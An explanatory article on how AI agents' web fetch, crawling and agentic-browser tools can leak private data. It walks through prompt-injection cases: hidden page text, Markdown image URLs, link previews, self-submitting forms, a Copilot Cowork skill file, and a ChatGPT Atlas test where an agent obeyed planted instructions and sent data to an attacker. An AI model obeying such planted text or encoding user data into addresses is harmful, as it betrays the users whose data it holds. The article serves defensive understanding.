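# How browsing and crawling tools can leak data from AI agents

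## What browsing and crawling tools do for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions that ordinary software carries out. The model itself only produces text, predicting each small chunk (a token) from everything written so far. Tools turn that text into searches, file edits, purchases or emails. Web tools give the agent information that its training could not, such as today's prices or a page published this morning.

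Browsing and crawling tools also create a security problem. An agent with a general web tool can read pages that anyone wrote and contact almost any server, often while holding its user's private material, such as emails, documents and the conversation so far. A stranger who plants instructions in a page may get the agent to send some of that material out. Researchers have studied the problem since about 2022, and most of it can be explained by a few basic facts about how agents, web addresses and language models work.

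### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user gives an agent the address of an article and asks for a summary. The software around the model sends it text containing the request, the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the rest of the conversation so far. The model cannot open the article itself. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Instead, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. In the sample call in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool is "web_fetch" and the only input is the article's address.

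The software around the model, called the harness, reads the tool call, sends the request over the network and receives the reply. It then runs the model again on the original messages, the tool call and the returned page. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

The page goes into the same context as the user's request and perhaps an email that the agent opened two turns earlier. It can be by far the longest item there. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a long research paper about 125,000. A one-line request is perhaps 20.

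Every tool call passes through the harness, which is ordinary code that can refuse the call. Anthropic's fetch tool, for instance, returns an error if the address is longer than 250 characters, and a developer can cap the number of fetches. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* calls the harness a practical point of intervention for this reason, and argues that testing a model alone reveals too little about the agent that people deploy. But when the model's provider runs the web tools on its own servers, the agent may search and fetch several times before the developer's application receives anything. The developer's code then cannot inspect each request before it is sent, and has to rely on the limits the provider offers.

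### Search, fetch, crawl, browse

A search tool takes a query and returns a list of results, usually with links and short extracts. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes one that Anthropic runs, which returns results with citations. The model writes the query, which goes to the search service and not to the sites in the list.

A fetch tool takes a web address and returns the text of that page, but it cannot click or type. Anthropic's version cannot read pages that are built by scripts in the browser. Agents often use fetch with search: the model searches for articles on a subject, picks a promising one and fetches it in full. Unlike a search query, a web address specifies a particular server, and the harness contacts that server unless it already has a saved copy of the page.

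A crawler fetches many pages by following links, and returns or saves their contents. The links it finds largely determine where it goes next, so nobody picks each address. An agent's crawler might cover only one company's documentation, while much larger crawls produce Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) covers about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, and that half contains 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts.

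An agentic browser is a web browser in which an agent can read pages and often click and type, usually with the user's logins. On October 15, 2026, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT extension for Chrome similar abilities. The extension's Chat mode can gather information from the user's open tabs, while its Work mode can operate them to send messages, fill out forms and download files (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*). Anthropic has a similar extension that acts "using your existing logins" (Anthropic, *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*).

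When someone logs in to a website, the site opens a session, which is its record that this browser may use that account. It also gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of text that identifies the session. The browser sends the cookie with later requests to the site, so the person does not have to enter the password on every page.

A session cookie is therefore about as useful as the password. Notebookcheck, a technology site, pointed out in August 2026 that such a cookie can give access to an account without the password or the second factor. An agent in the user's browser does not need to see the cookie, because the browser attaches it to the agent's requests just as it does to the user's.

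Some products keep the agent out of the user's own browser sessions. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser with its own separate state, and directs users to the Chrome extension when a task needs their existing profile, cookies and open tabs. This separation helps, but an agent that starts with no accounts can still gain access to several as the user logs in to sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an agent with a virtual browser, explains that the user takes over to log in when a task requires it, and that the cookies then persist from one session to the next.

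### What a web address contains

Here is an invented address, of the kind a library catalogue might use:

`https://library.example/books/search?subject=gardening&page=2`

The first part, "https", is the scheme, which means the software should use an encrypted connection. The host, "library.example", identifies the server to contact, and the path, "/books/search", names something on that server. Everything after the question mark is the query string, a set of labelled values that the server's program takes as input. Here, the values set the subject to gardening and request the second page of results.

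The host in a URL determines who receives the request, and the path and query string are sent to them with it. Encryption hides the path and query string from onlookers along the way, but the server has to read them to answer. The server also receives the time of the request, the network address of the machine that made it and, usually, a line identifying the requesting software. If a browser made the request and holds a cookie for the site, the server receives that too and can use it to tie the request to an account. If a fetch tool on the provider's servers made the request, the network address is normally the provider's, not the user's.

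Most servers write these details to a log, one line per request. The line usually includes the full path and query string, and the server writes it even if the page doesn't exist and the visitor gets an error. Whoever runs the site decides how long to keep the log. Anthropic offers some customers an arrangement under which it retains none of their data, and its fetch tool can run under those terms. The arrangement doesn't cover the websites the tool visits, and Anthropic warns that their publishers "may retain any parameters passed to the URL".

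### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an everyday example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV that directs the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

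Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name and gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could affect other people's sessions remotely by leaving instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve later. One of their cases was Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. Text on the page could steer the model even if the text was invisible to the user.

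People now put such text on real pages. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in the half of the Common Crawl collection they searched, or roughly eight pages in every million. This is probably an undercount, because they searched for known phrasings and would have missed new ones. Site operators had planted about four fifths of the injections themselves. Most had little to do with theft. In a slightly larger set that included other sources, thousands were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to identify automated visitors, and about 1,500 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so a person looking at the page would not see them.

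Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreak comes from the user, who tries to talk the model out of its developer's restrictions, typically by inventing a scenario in which no restrictions apply. When the injection is in a web page, the user is the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as irrelevant to them, since they think the worst outcome is a chatbot that embarrasses its maker. The research literature has not helped much, since Greshake and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for users who attack their own chatbot.

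### Why models cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model receives all of an agent's text as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show which parts come from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool, and developers train the model to use information from tool output without following instructions in it. But these distinctions hold only as well as the model has learned them, because nothing outside the model enforces them.

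A programmer can send an SQL database the command and the user's data separately, and the database will then never run the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model processes all of its text the same way, by predicting the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, so he considers the comparison dangerous.

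*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) gives some direct evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity at a given token and estimate whose text the model is treating it as. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels so that the probes would learn only the effect of the labels. When they tried the probes on a conversation about gardening, the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct label, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words. The readings depended almost entirely on how the text sounded rather than how it was labelled.

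That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found similar results in others. They also linked the confusion to actual leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give up data, 2% succeeded when the probes measured the least confusion and 70% when they measured the most. How a web page sounds is an unreliable guide for a model because the page's author controls it.

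Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, and models often do, but the training doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), which compares the attack to a phishing email aimed at the AI, calls robustness against it "a hard, open problem".

### Exfiltration

Exfiltration means moving private data to someone who should not have it. An attacker who targets an agent may not need to break in, because the agent already has permission to read the data. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. One of the emails contains a prompt injection, and the agent looks up the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. The user had only given the agent access to the mailbox and asked it to write replies, which was enough for the attack to work. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination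 of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

An AI agent's fetch tool can leak data, but the risk is less obvious than with an email account because developers add the tool to retrieve information. In the documentation for its own fetch tool, Anthropic warns of exfiltration and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that is not sensitive. People in the industry still tend to speak of "web access" as though it were a single, fairly mild permission.

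## Why a tool that fetches pages can also send data out

Fetching a page seems like a way of receiving data, but the agent has to send a request first, and the request contains the page's address. The argument that a fetch tool can leak data has four premises:

1. A request discloses its full address to the server that receives it.
2. The model chooses the address.
3. The model can write anything it has read into the address.
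4. Anyone can run a server.

If all four hold, an agent with an unrestricted fetch tool can send any data it has to anyone.

In the library address from earlier, the query string set the subject to gardening. The model could write the user's phone number there instead. The catalogue would find no matching books, but the library's log would contain the phone number. If the model also replaced the library's host with a stranger's, the number would go to the stranger instead.

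People rarely worry about what an address discloses when they browse, because whoever wrote the link didn't know their secrets. But a model may have the user's emails and documents in its context when it writes an address.

The conclusion is about what the tool allows, but a model may well refuse to misuse it. The second and third premises also depend on the harness, and both OpenAI and Anthropic limit which addresses their models can compose and open. Without such a limit, the main protection is the model's own judgement.

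### Objections

Web requests come in several types, called methods. A GET request retrieves a page, while a POST request submits something, such as a completed form. A fetch tool may be able to make only GET requests, which *RFC 9110*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for these methods, describes as "essentially read-only". A developer might therefore object that fetching a page is read-only.

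But that phrase describes what the request does to the server. Software that sends a GET request isn't requesting a change on the server, so a crawler can follow thousands of links without accidentally deleting someone's files. The standard still allows the server to log the request, and the IETF warns that a form that uses GET can put sensitive data in the address. The rule is meant to protect websites from accidental changes and doesn't keep visitors' data secret. *The Read-Only Lie*, by the blogger dyb, makes the same point about Anthropic's fetch tool, saying that "read-only" described the method and not the flow of information.

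A web address can hold a lot of data. Modern web software typically accepts addresses of considerably more than 8,000 bytes, according to the IETF's *Building Protocols with HTTP*. That is room for about 1,300 English words, which is longer than most emails. Anthropic's limit of 250 characters is much stricter, but a password or a bank account number would still fit, and the agent can usually make more than one request. A short address can also carry a link that lets anyone download a whole file.

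Some developers check the model's answers for private data before the user sees them. This doesn't help much, because the data leaves through the address in a tool call, and the answer can still be a good summary of the page. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested such leaks on a small model and found that checks on the answer missed 95% of them.

A user who notices a leak is usually too late to stop it, since the server receives the data when the agent requests the address. Some products show each tool call, so an attentive user might spot a strange address. But ordinary addresses are also full of long codes that mean nothing to a reader, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that software often makes requests in the background, for instance to load an image or preview a link.

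### Arbitrary export

An unrestricted fetch tool allows arbitrary export, meaning that the agent can send any content to any recipient with no one watching. An email tool also lets the agent choose the content and recipient, which is why many developers make the agent ask for approval before it sends a message. They are less likely to require approval for a page request, although it can send out the same data.

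Taking away any one part changes the risk considerably. For example, if the agent can only open addresses that other people wrote, it can no longer insert a phone number, but its choice of address can still reveal a little. According to dyb's calculation, choosing one of 27 links on a page conveys log₂(27), or about 4.75 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), which is enough for a single letter. A freely written address of 8,000 characters can hold roughly ten thousand times as much.

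Suppose the agent can write any address, but only on its user's company website. A planted instruction might still get the phone number into the company's log, but an outside attacker can't read that log. This protection fails if the approved site lets strangers collect data there, which is surprisingly hard to rule out.

If a person sees each unusual address before the agent opens it, they can refuse. For links that OpenAI cannot verify, ChatGPT displays the address and warns that the link may share data from the conversation. Data then leaks through such a link only if the user approves it, though people do click through warnings. Reading the logs the next day is a much weaker protection, because it can reveal a leak and perhaps prevent the next one but can't retrieve the data.

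### Published outbound channels

An outbound channel is any action by the agent or its display that lets an outsider learn something. The simplest is a page request. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated a leak through a page request in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Willison recounts in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* how text in a tiny font on a web page led the agent to gather code and passwords from the user's project and open an address that contained them.

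A chatbot can leak data through images in its answers, even without a fetch tool. Chatbots usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To include an image, the model writes the image's address, which can contain data just as a page's address can. The user's browser then fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the server at that address. The browser makes this request, so the harness can't block it by refusing a tool call.

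Johann Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko discovered this independently in the spring of 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023) describes Samoilenko's version, which used an image one pixel wide in ChatGPT. Rehberger's version was in Microsoft's Bing Chat, and he describes it in *Bing Chat* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Text on the user's open page, which could have been a comment or an advertisement, took control of the chatbot. Two turns later, the chatbot's answer included an image whose address contained a summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page. The user didn't have to click anything.

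Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on April 8, 2023, and Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had a fix in place. From what he could tell, the fix was at least partly a content security policy, a set of rules that limit where the browser can load a page's content from. Bing Chat could then show images from only a few Microsoft hosts. OpenAI began to address the problem in ChatGPT in December 2023.

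The same flaw has also appeared repeatedly in other products. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger writes of dozens of cases since 2023 and considers it one of the most common vulnerabilities in AI applications. In December 2025, PromptArmor reported the flaw in HuggingChat, a chat app for open models, to its maker, Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not respond, according to PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*.

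A content security policy doesn't always help either. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. One click on a crafted link made Copilot search the user's data and put the results in an image address, and the chain included a way around the policy. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* outlines the steps. The Next Web reported that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link because it was on a genuine Microsoft domain.

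When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app often fetches the page to show a preview with its title and a picture. If an agent posts the link, that fetch can send the site any data the agent put in the address. Rehberger raised this problem in 2024, and *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) repeats his advice that software posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

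Without a link preview, an attacker who gets an agent to post a link still needs the user to click it. A preview makes the same type of request without a click. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes a test of OpenClaw, an agent that people can control through messaging apps. OpenClaw was exposed under Telegram's default settings, but the data no longer arrived after PromptArmor turned previews off by changing one line in OpenClaw's configuration.

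An agentic browser that can type and click can also fill out a form. A form that uses POST puts its contents in the body of the request, so the address may look ordinary, and limiting the address's length doesn't limit how much data the form can send.

An agent that cannot type or click may still be able to submit a form. Superhuman's AI email assistant could load images only from certain sites, including Google's document site. That site also hosts Google Forms, which stores answers sent in the address of a GET request. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that an instruction in one email could make the assistant load an "image" whose address submitted the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Willison notes that Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

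**Search queries.** The model can put private data in a search query, but it can't choose who receives it. The query goes to the search service, where an attacker normally can't see it. The user may still object to sharing their medical results, for example, with a search company. The greater risk of theft by a stranger is that the agent then opens one of the results. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) treats web search mainly as a way for hostile text to reach the agent, which could then leak data by browsing an attacker's site.

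### A message to the user's own inbox

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent for office work that can read nearly everything its user can in Microsoft 365. It can also send email, post in the chat app Teams and edit documents. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. However, it sends messages to its own user without asking, and users have no setting to change this.

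A message sent under this exception can give a stranger the user's files, even though the user already has access to the data. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this in May 2026. The user in the demonstration had uploaded a skill, a file of instructions for a type of task, and five of its 81 lines were a prompt injection. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent posted the recap to the user in Teams. The recap included images on an attacker's server, and Teams requested them as soon as the user opened the message.

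The image addresses contained download links for the user's files. Microsoft 365 can create links that work without a login for anyone who has them. The attacker could therefore download a whole spreadsheet through a link of ordinary length, and the agent didn't have to fit the spreadsheet's contents into the address.

The user had little chance of noticing. Copilot Cowork's activity log showed that the agent had posted to Teams, but it did not show the message's harmful contents, even when the user clicked on that step. An approval request might not have helped much either, if it had only named the user as the recipient.

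The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. These trials show that the route exists, but five trials of one injection are too few to estimate how often attacks succeed in general, and PromptArmor sells protection against this type of risk. PromptArmor also found that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, leaked more files than the automatic setting that switched between it and a smaller one, because Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents.

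Administrators can block the download links, but users can then view the affected files only in a browser and can't open them in Word or Excel.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have known a version of this problem for more than fifty years. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can prevent the program from reading any other data, but the program might still send its owner the data it was given. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He observed that, unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer with no evidence.

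Unlike Lampson's program, an agent usually has an honest developer, and the harmful instructions arrive while it is running. This makes little difference to confinement, which is meant to work whatever the program tries to do.

Lampson listed ways for the program to get data out. It could write to a file that its owner can read, or send its owner a message. It could encode the data in the bill for its services, since its owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could read the message from changes in the machine's speed. He called this last type a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all". An open channel, such as an email or a form, exists to carry information.

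dyb calls leaks through web addresses covert, but for a freely written address this seems wrong. A query string exists to give the server information, so a phone number there is an open channel carrying the wrong contents, much like Lampson's bill. The covert channels are the ones that remain when the agent cannot write addresses freely: which link it opens, in what order, how many times and when. The difference matters in practice, because a harness can search an address for a phone number but can't easily find one in the timing of twenty innocent-looking requests.

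Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the program can't call any other program. He thought this was impractical, and for an agent it would mean no web access. Another of his rules is that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. Copilot Cowork broke this rule. Microsoft controlled what the agent could send to other people, but the agent could pass a message to Teams, which then contacted whatever server was named in the message.

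Lampson's masking rule lets the customer determine everything the program puts into its channels, both open and covert. A web tool that opens only addresses the user typed comes close to this. Where full control is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting how much a channel can carry. For example, a strict format for the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

Whether a leak of 4.75 bits per request is small enough depends on the secret. A long report would take thousands of requests to leak, but a six-digit login code would take only five.

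## What an agent's browser or crawler is able to read

An agent can leak only what it can read, which varies widely between products. A fetch tool on a provider's server may read only public pages, while an agent in the user's own browser may read their bank balance, the password they have just typed and pages on their employer's private network.

### Public pages and logins

A simple fetch tool has the narrowest access, because it can read only public pages. It sends no cookies, so each site treats it as an anonymous visitor. The data at risk is then whatever the agent already has from elsewhere, such as the conversation or a connected mailbox. But "public" covers more than people might expect, because it includes document links that work without a login, like those in the Copilot Cowork attack.

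An agent that uses its user's logins may also be able to read their email, medical records and company accounts. Auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. OpenAI's Chrome extension gives its agent Codex similar access, and the examples in *Codex Chrome extension* include Gmail, LinkedIn, Salesforce and a company's internal tools.

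Logging in also exposes the agent to more text from strangers. Anyone can send an email to the user's inbox, for example, so a single page may contain both a secret and an instruction to leak it.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers had a version of this problem long before agents existed. Suppose a user logs in to their bank in one tab and opens a stranger's website in another. The stranger's page can contain a script, a small program that the browser runs. If browsers had no rule against it, the script could load the bank's page using the bank's cookie and read the user's balance.

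Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin can't read data that belongs to another unless the other site explicitly allows it. An origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. (The port is a number that distinguishes services on the same machine, and addresses usually leave it out.) Every page at `https://bank.example` has the same origin. A stranger's page on another site has a different one, so its script can't read the bank's page or its cookies.

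The policy also applies within a single page. Many pages contain an iframe, a frame that displays another page inside the first. Advertisements, videos and payment forms often work this way. The policy prevents an ad in an iframe on an email site from reading the emails around it.

The University of Washington dates the policy to 1995. Franziska Roesner, a computer science professor there, recalls that in the 1990s just visiting a bad website could expose a user to an attack. Browsers have since improved so much that "you can safely visit just about any website".

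The same-origin policy restricts what a script from one site can read from another. It doesn't stop a user from reading their balance in one tab and typing it into a form in another. An agent that reads pages as the user does can do the same. The browser gives the model the page's text or a screenshot, the model generates the text to enter, and the browser types it. The policy doesn't block this because no script from one site is reading another.

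The bank's page and the stranger's page may then be in the same context, where only the model's training keeps them apart. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) that the policy becomes only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They also acknowledge that agents have good reasons to read across sites. A useful summary may need the text in a page's frames, and some requests involve several tabs.

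### Tests of seven agentic browsers

Roesner and her colleague David Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. These were Brave (with its Leo assistant), OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome (with Gemini), Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge (with Copilot), Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They tested Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, which let ChatGPT click and type.

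Researchers checked what each agent read, including frames, other tabs and hidden text. They also checked whether it could read or type text in forms, and how much it carried over from one tab or chat to the next.

The test pages listed animals that someone named Alice liked. The main page listed cats, a frame inside it listed horses, and a page in another tab listed koalas. Another page listed donkeys in an element that the browser didn't display. The researchers asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame. They also put copies of the frame and the other tab's page on another domain to see whether the origin made a difference.

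Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behavior if an agent showed it even once. After a failure, they tried at least three more times in new chats. A "no" still doesn't prove that the product couldn't do something, because the model may have declined to do it. The table gives their main results on reading.

| Product | Frames from another site | Tabs from another site | Hidden text | Masked passwords | Chat history across tabs |
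|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
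| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The products that could not read frames from another site could not read frames from the page's own site either, which is a stricter limit than the same-origin policy sets. Copilot's answers suggested that it received no sign that the frames existed. In ordinary Atlas, ChatGPT sometimes included text from frames in early trials, so the model's training may have been all that stopped it from doing so later.

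Copilot was the only agent that freely read tabs from other sites, even though it couldn't read frames. Comet could read a second tab only if both tabs were from the same site. In ordinary Atlas, ChatGPT suggested summarising one tab and then the other so that both would be in the chat, but it then confused their contents.

All seven products could read pages as the logged-in user saw them. In Atlas's Agent Mode, the user first had to switch on the use of their logins.

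Some of the differences come from whether an agent receives a page as a screenshot, as its underlying structure (the document object model, or DOM), or both. A screenshot contains whatever is on the screen, whichever site it came from. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode seemed to read other sites' frames from screenshots, since they missed text that was out of view inside the frame.

The page's structure also includes text that the browser never displays. Most of the injections in Common Crawl were hidden this way, so an agent that reads such text is exposed to instructions its user can't see.

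Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode also read a password that the browser displayed as dots. The dots hide a password from someone looking over the user's shoulder, but software that reads the field gets the actual characters. Leaking a password is more serious than leaking a bank balance, because a thief may be able to use the password to get into the account.

Microsoft helped fund the study with gifts, and its browser did better than most. However, the researchers report that Copilot was the only agent to read other sites' tabs without permission, and they published their test pages so that others can repeat the work.

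### The demonstration on ChatGPT Atlas

If a browser agent can read other sites' frames and type into forms, a successful prompt injection is enough to make it leak data between sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the full attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page contained a frame from another domain, a form that submitted itself, and an instruction to summarise everything, including the frame, in the form. When they asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, it followed the instruction, and the form sent the frame's contents to a server acting as the attacker's.

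The attack also worked in reverse, with the instruction in the frame and the private text in the page around it. This version is probably more realistic. For example, an ad in a frame on an email site has private messages around it. A stranger's page rarely has anything secret in its frames, because many sensitive sites don't let strangers' pages frame them and browsers often withhold cookies from frames.

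Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could also read other sites' frames and type text. They refused to follow the instructions on a simple test page, even though Roesner and Kohlbrenner had asked them to. The researchers attribute these refusals to the models' training. The researchers weren't trying to develop sophisticated injections, and they expect that a better one could succeed.

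Roesner and Kohlbrenner were particularly concerned about Claude for Chrome, an extension that has permission to access every site and could run its own scripts in a page, even inside a frame from another site. In one trial, an instruction in a frame led Claude to change the surrounding page with a script, although the user had to confirm first. In their advice to the public, they caution most strongly against this product, and their paper recommends avoiding all agentic browsers for now.

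The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because the report did not include an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

OpenAI's objection has some merit. The researchers used a simplified injection on a page they had built, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed. But they were studying whether anything besides the model would stop a leak between sites, and nothing did in this demonstration.

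### Firefox's fixed extract

Firefox AI Mode gave its chatbot almost none of this access. The user accessed the chatbot through their own account with a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, and it received information about a page only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button. Firefox then wrote a prompt that included the tab's title, the text of the main page and a request for a summary, but left out any frames. The user could see the whole prompt in the chat.

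A planted instruction could still distort the summary. The extract could also include private text, since Firefox took it from the page as the user saw it. But the instruction couldn't make the chatbot read another tab, because Firefox gave the chatbot no way to. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it would work even if the injection fooled the model completely.

The drawback is that the chatbot couldn't do much for the user. For example, it couldn't compare two open tabs or fill out a form. The University of Washington describes Firefox AI Mode as both the least risky and the most limited browser in the study.

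### Chat memory, browsing history and files

Chat memory gives an agent access to pages from earlier browsing. Near the end of the tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet to name all the animals that Alice liked. It correctly listed seven, drawing on past conversations and pages they had visited. A user who closes a tab containing medical results may wrongly assume that the agent no longer has them.

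Users can also find it hard to tell what a product remembers. The October 2025 launch notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* state that Agent Mode cannot read or write ChatGPT memories, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that it used chat history across tabs. OpenAI may treat saved memories and chat history as separate features, but few users would know the difference.

An agent can also remember information without remembering where it came from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake during the visit, but later give the user that number when asked how to call the bank. This wouldn't require a prompt injection, since the agent only has to remember a false statement.

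Browsing history can also reveal private data, because the addresses in it can contain search terms or links that work without a login. OpenAI warns that the history can also include internal addresses and activity from the user's other devices. The Codex extension must ask the user each time before it uses the history, and there is no option to always allow access.

A browser can also open files on the user's computer, through addresses that begin with "file" instead of "https". An agent with this access might read tax returns, or the keys a programmer uses to log in to servers. According to OpenAI's launch notes for Atlas, Agent Mode could not access the file system. The Codex extension can upload files only after the user turns on a separate setting in Chrome. Developers of simple fetch tools can avoid the problem by accepting only addresses that begin with "http" or "https".

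### Internal network addresses

Some pages can be reached only from inside a particular network, such as a company's staff wiki, database control panel, or unfinished versions of its website. The company may not have put passwords on all of them, because outsiders can't connect. Machines rented from a cloud provider can often also get their own access keys from an internal address.

A crawler that runs inside the network can reach these pages. An outsider who can influence which addresses it fetches may be able to read the pages through it. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, because the attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker couldn't make directly. The problem is older than AI agents and affects many kinds of web software that fetch addresses for their users. Agents add to the risk because the model often chooses which addresses to fetch after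 reading text that strangers wrote.

Firecrawl, a crawler that extracts web pages for language models, had this flaw until December 2024. Websites often redirect visitors to a different address, for instance when a page has moved. According to the developers' advisory, CVE-2024-56800, a malicious site could redirect the crawler to an address on Firecrawl's local network, and the crawler would return the contents of the internal page. The developers fixed their hosted service and released a corrected version for people who run their own copy.

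To catch this attack, a harness has to check the destination of every redirect as well as the first address. It also has to check the IP address it is about to contact, because a host name that looks public can point to an internal machine. Running the crawler on a machine with no connection to the internal network is more dependable than these checks.

What a browsing tool can read depends on where it runs. A fetch tool on a provider's servers normally can't reach the user's office network, but an agent in the user's browser at work can often reach whatever the user can. The same-origin policy doesn't restrict a crawler, because the policy applies to scripts running in a browser.

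### Ambient authority and least privilege

The logged-in browser and the internal crawler share a weakness that security researchers call ambient authority. A program has ambient authority if it can use a permission because of the account or machine it runs on, without specifying which permission or on whose behalf. For example, the browser attaches the bank's cookie to the agent's request whether the user or a planted instruction prompted it. The staff wiki may answer any request from inside the network, including one that an outsider prompted.

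The usual remedy is the principle of least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The principle also limits the damage from a prompt injection, because an agent can't leak pages it has no access to.

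An agent needs one page and no logins to summarise a public article. It needs the restaurant's site and perhaps the user's calendar to book a restaurant. If it runs in the user's main browser, it may have access to all of the user's accounts during either task. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* therefore recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, such as banking and healthcare.

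OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a more separate setup, in which the agent's browser runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and logins. The agent can't use the open tabs, history or saved passwords in the user's own browser, and by default ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site. The agent still gains access to more data as the user signs in to more sites.

Several products now keep passwords away from the model. Google's password manager can sign Gemini in to a site without sharing the password, and 1Password can do the same for Claude. This prevents a thief from getting the password through the agent, but once signed in, the agent can still read whatever is in the account.

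The Codex extension has far more access than most tasks need. When users install it, Chrome may ask them to let the extension read and change all their data on all websites. OpenAI's software then asks for approval before Codex uses each new site. Chrome doesn't enforce this narrower limit, so it depends on OpenAI's software working correctly. Users can also turn these approvals off with one setting.

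Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a program with a single job, because the developer doesn't know what the user will ask for. A person or program has to decide which sites each new task requires.

### Changes since the tests

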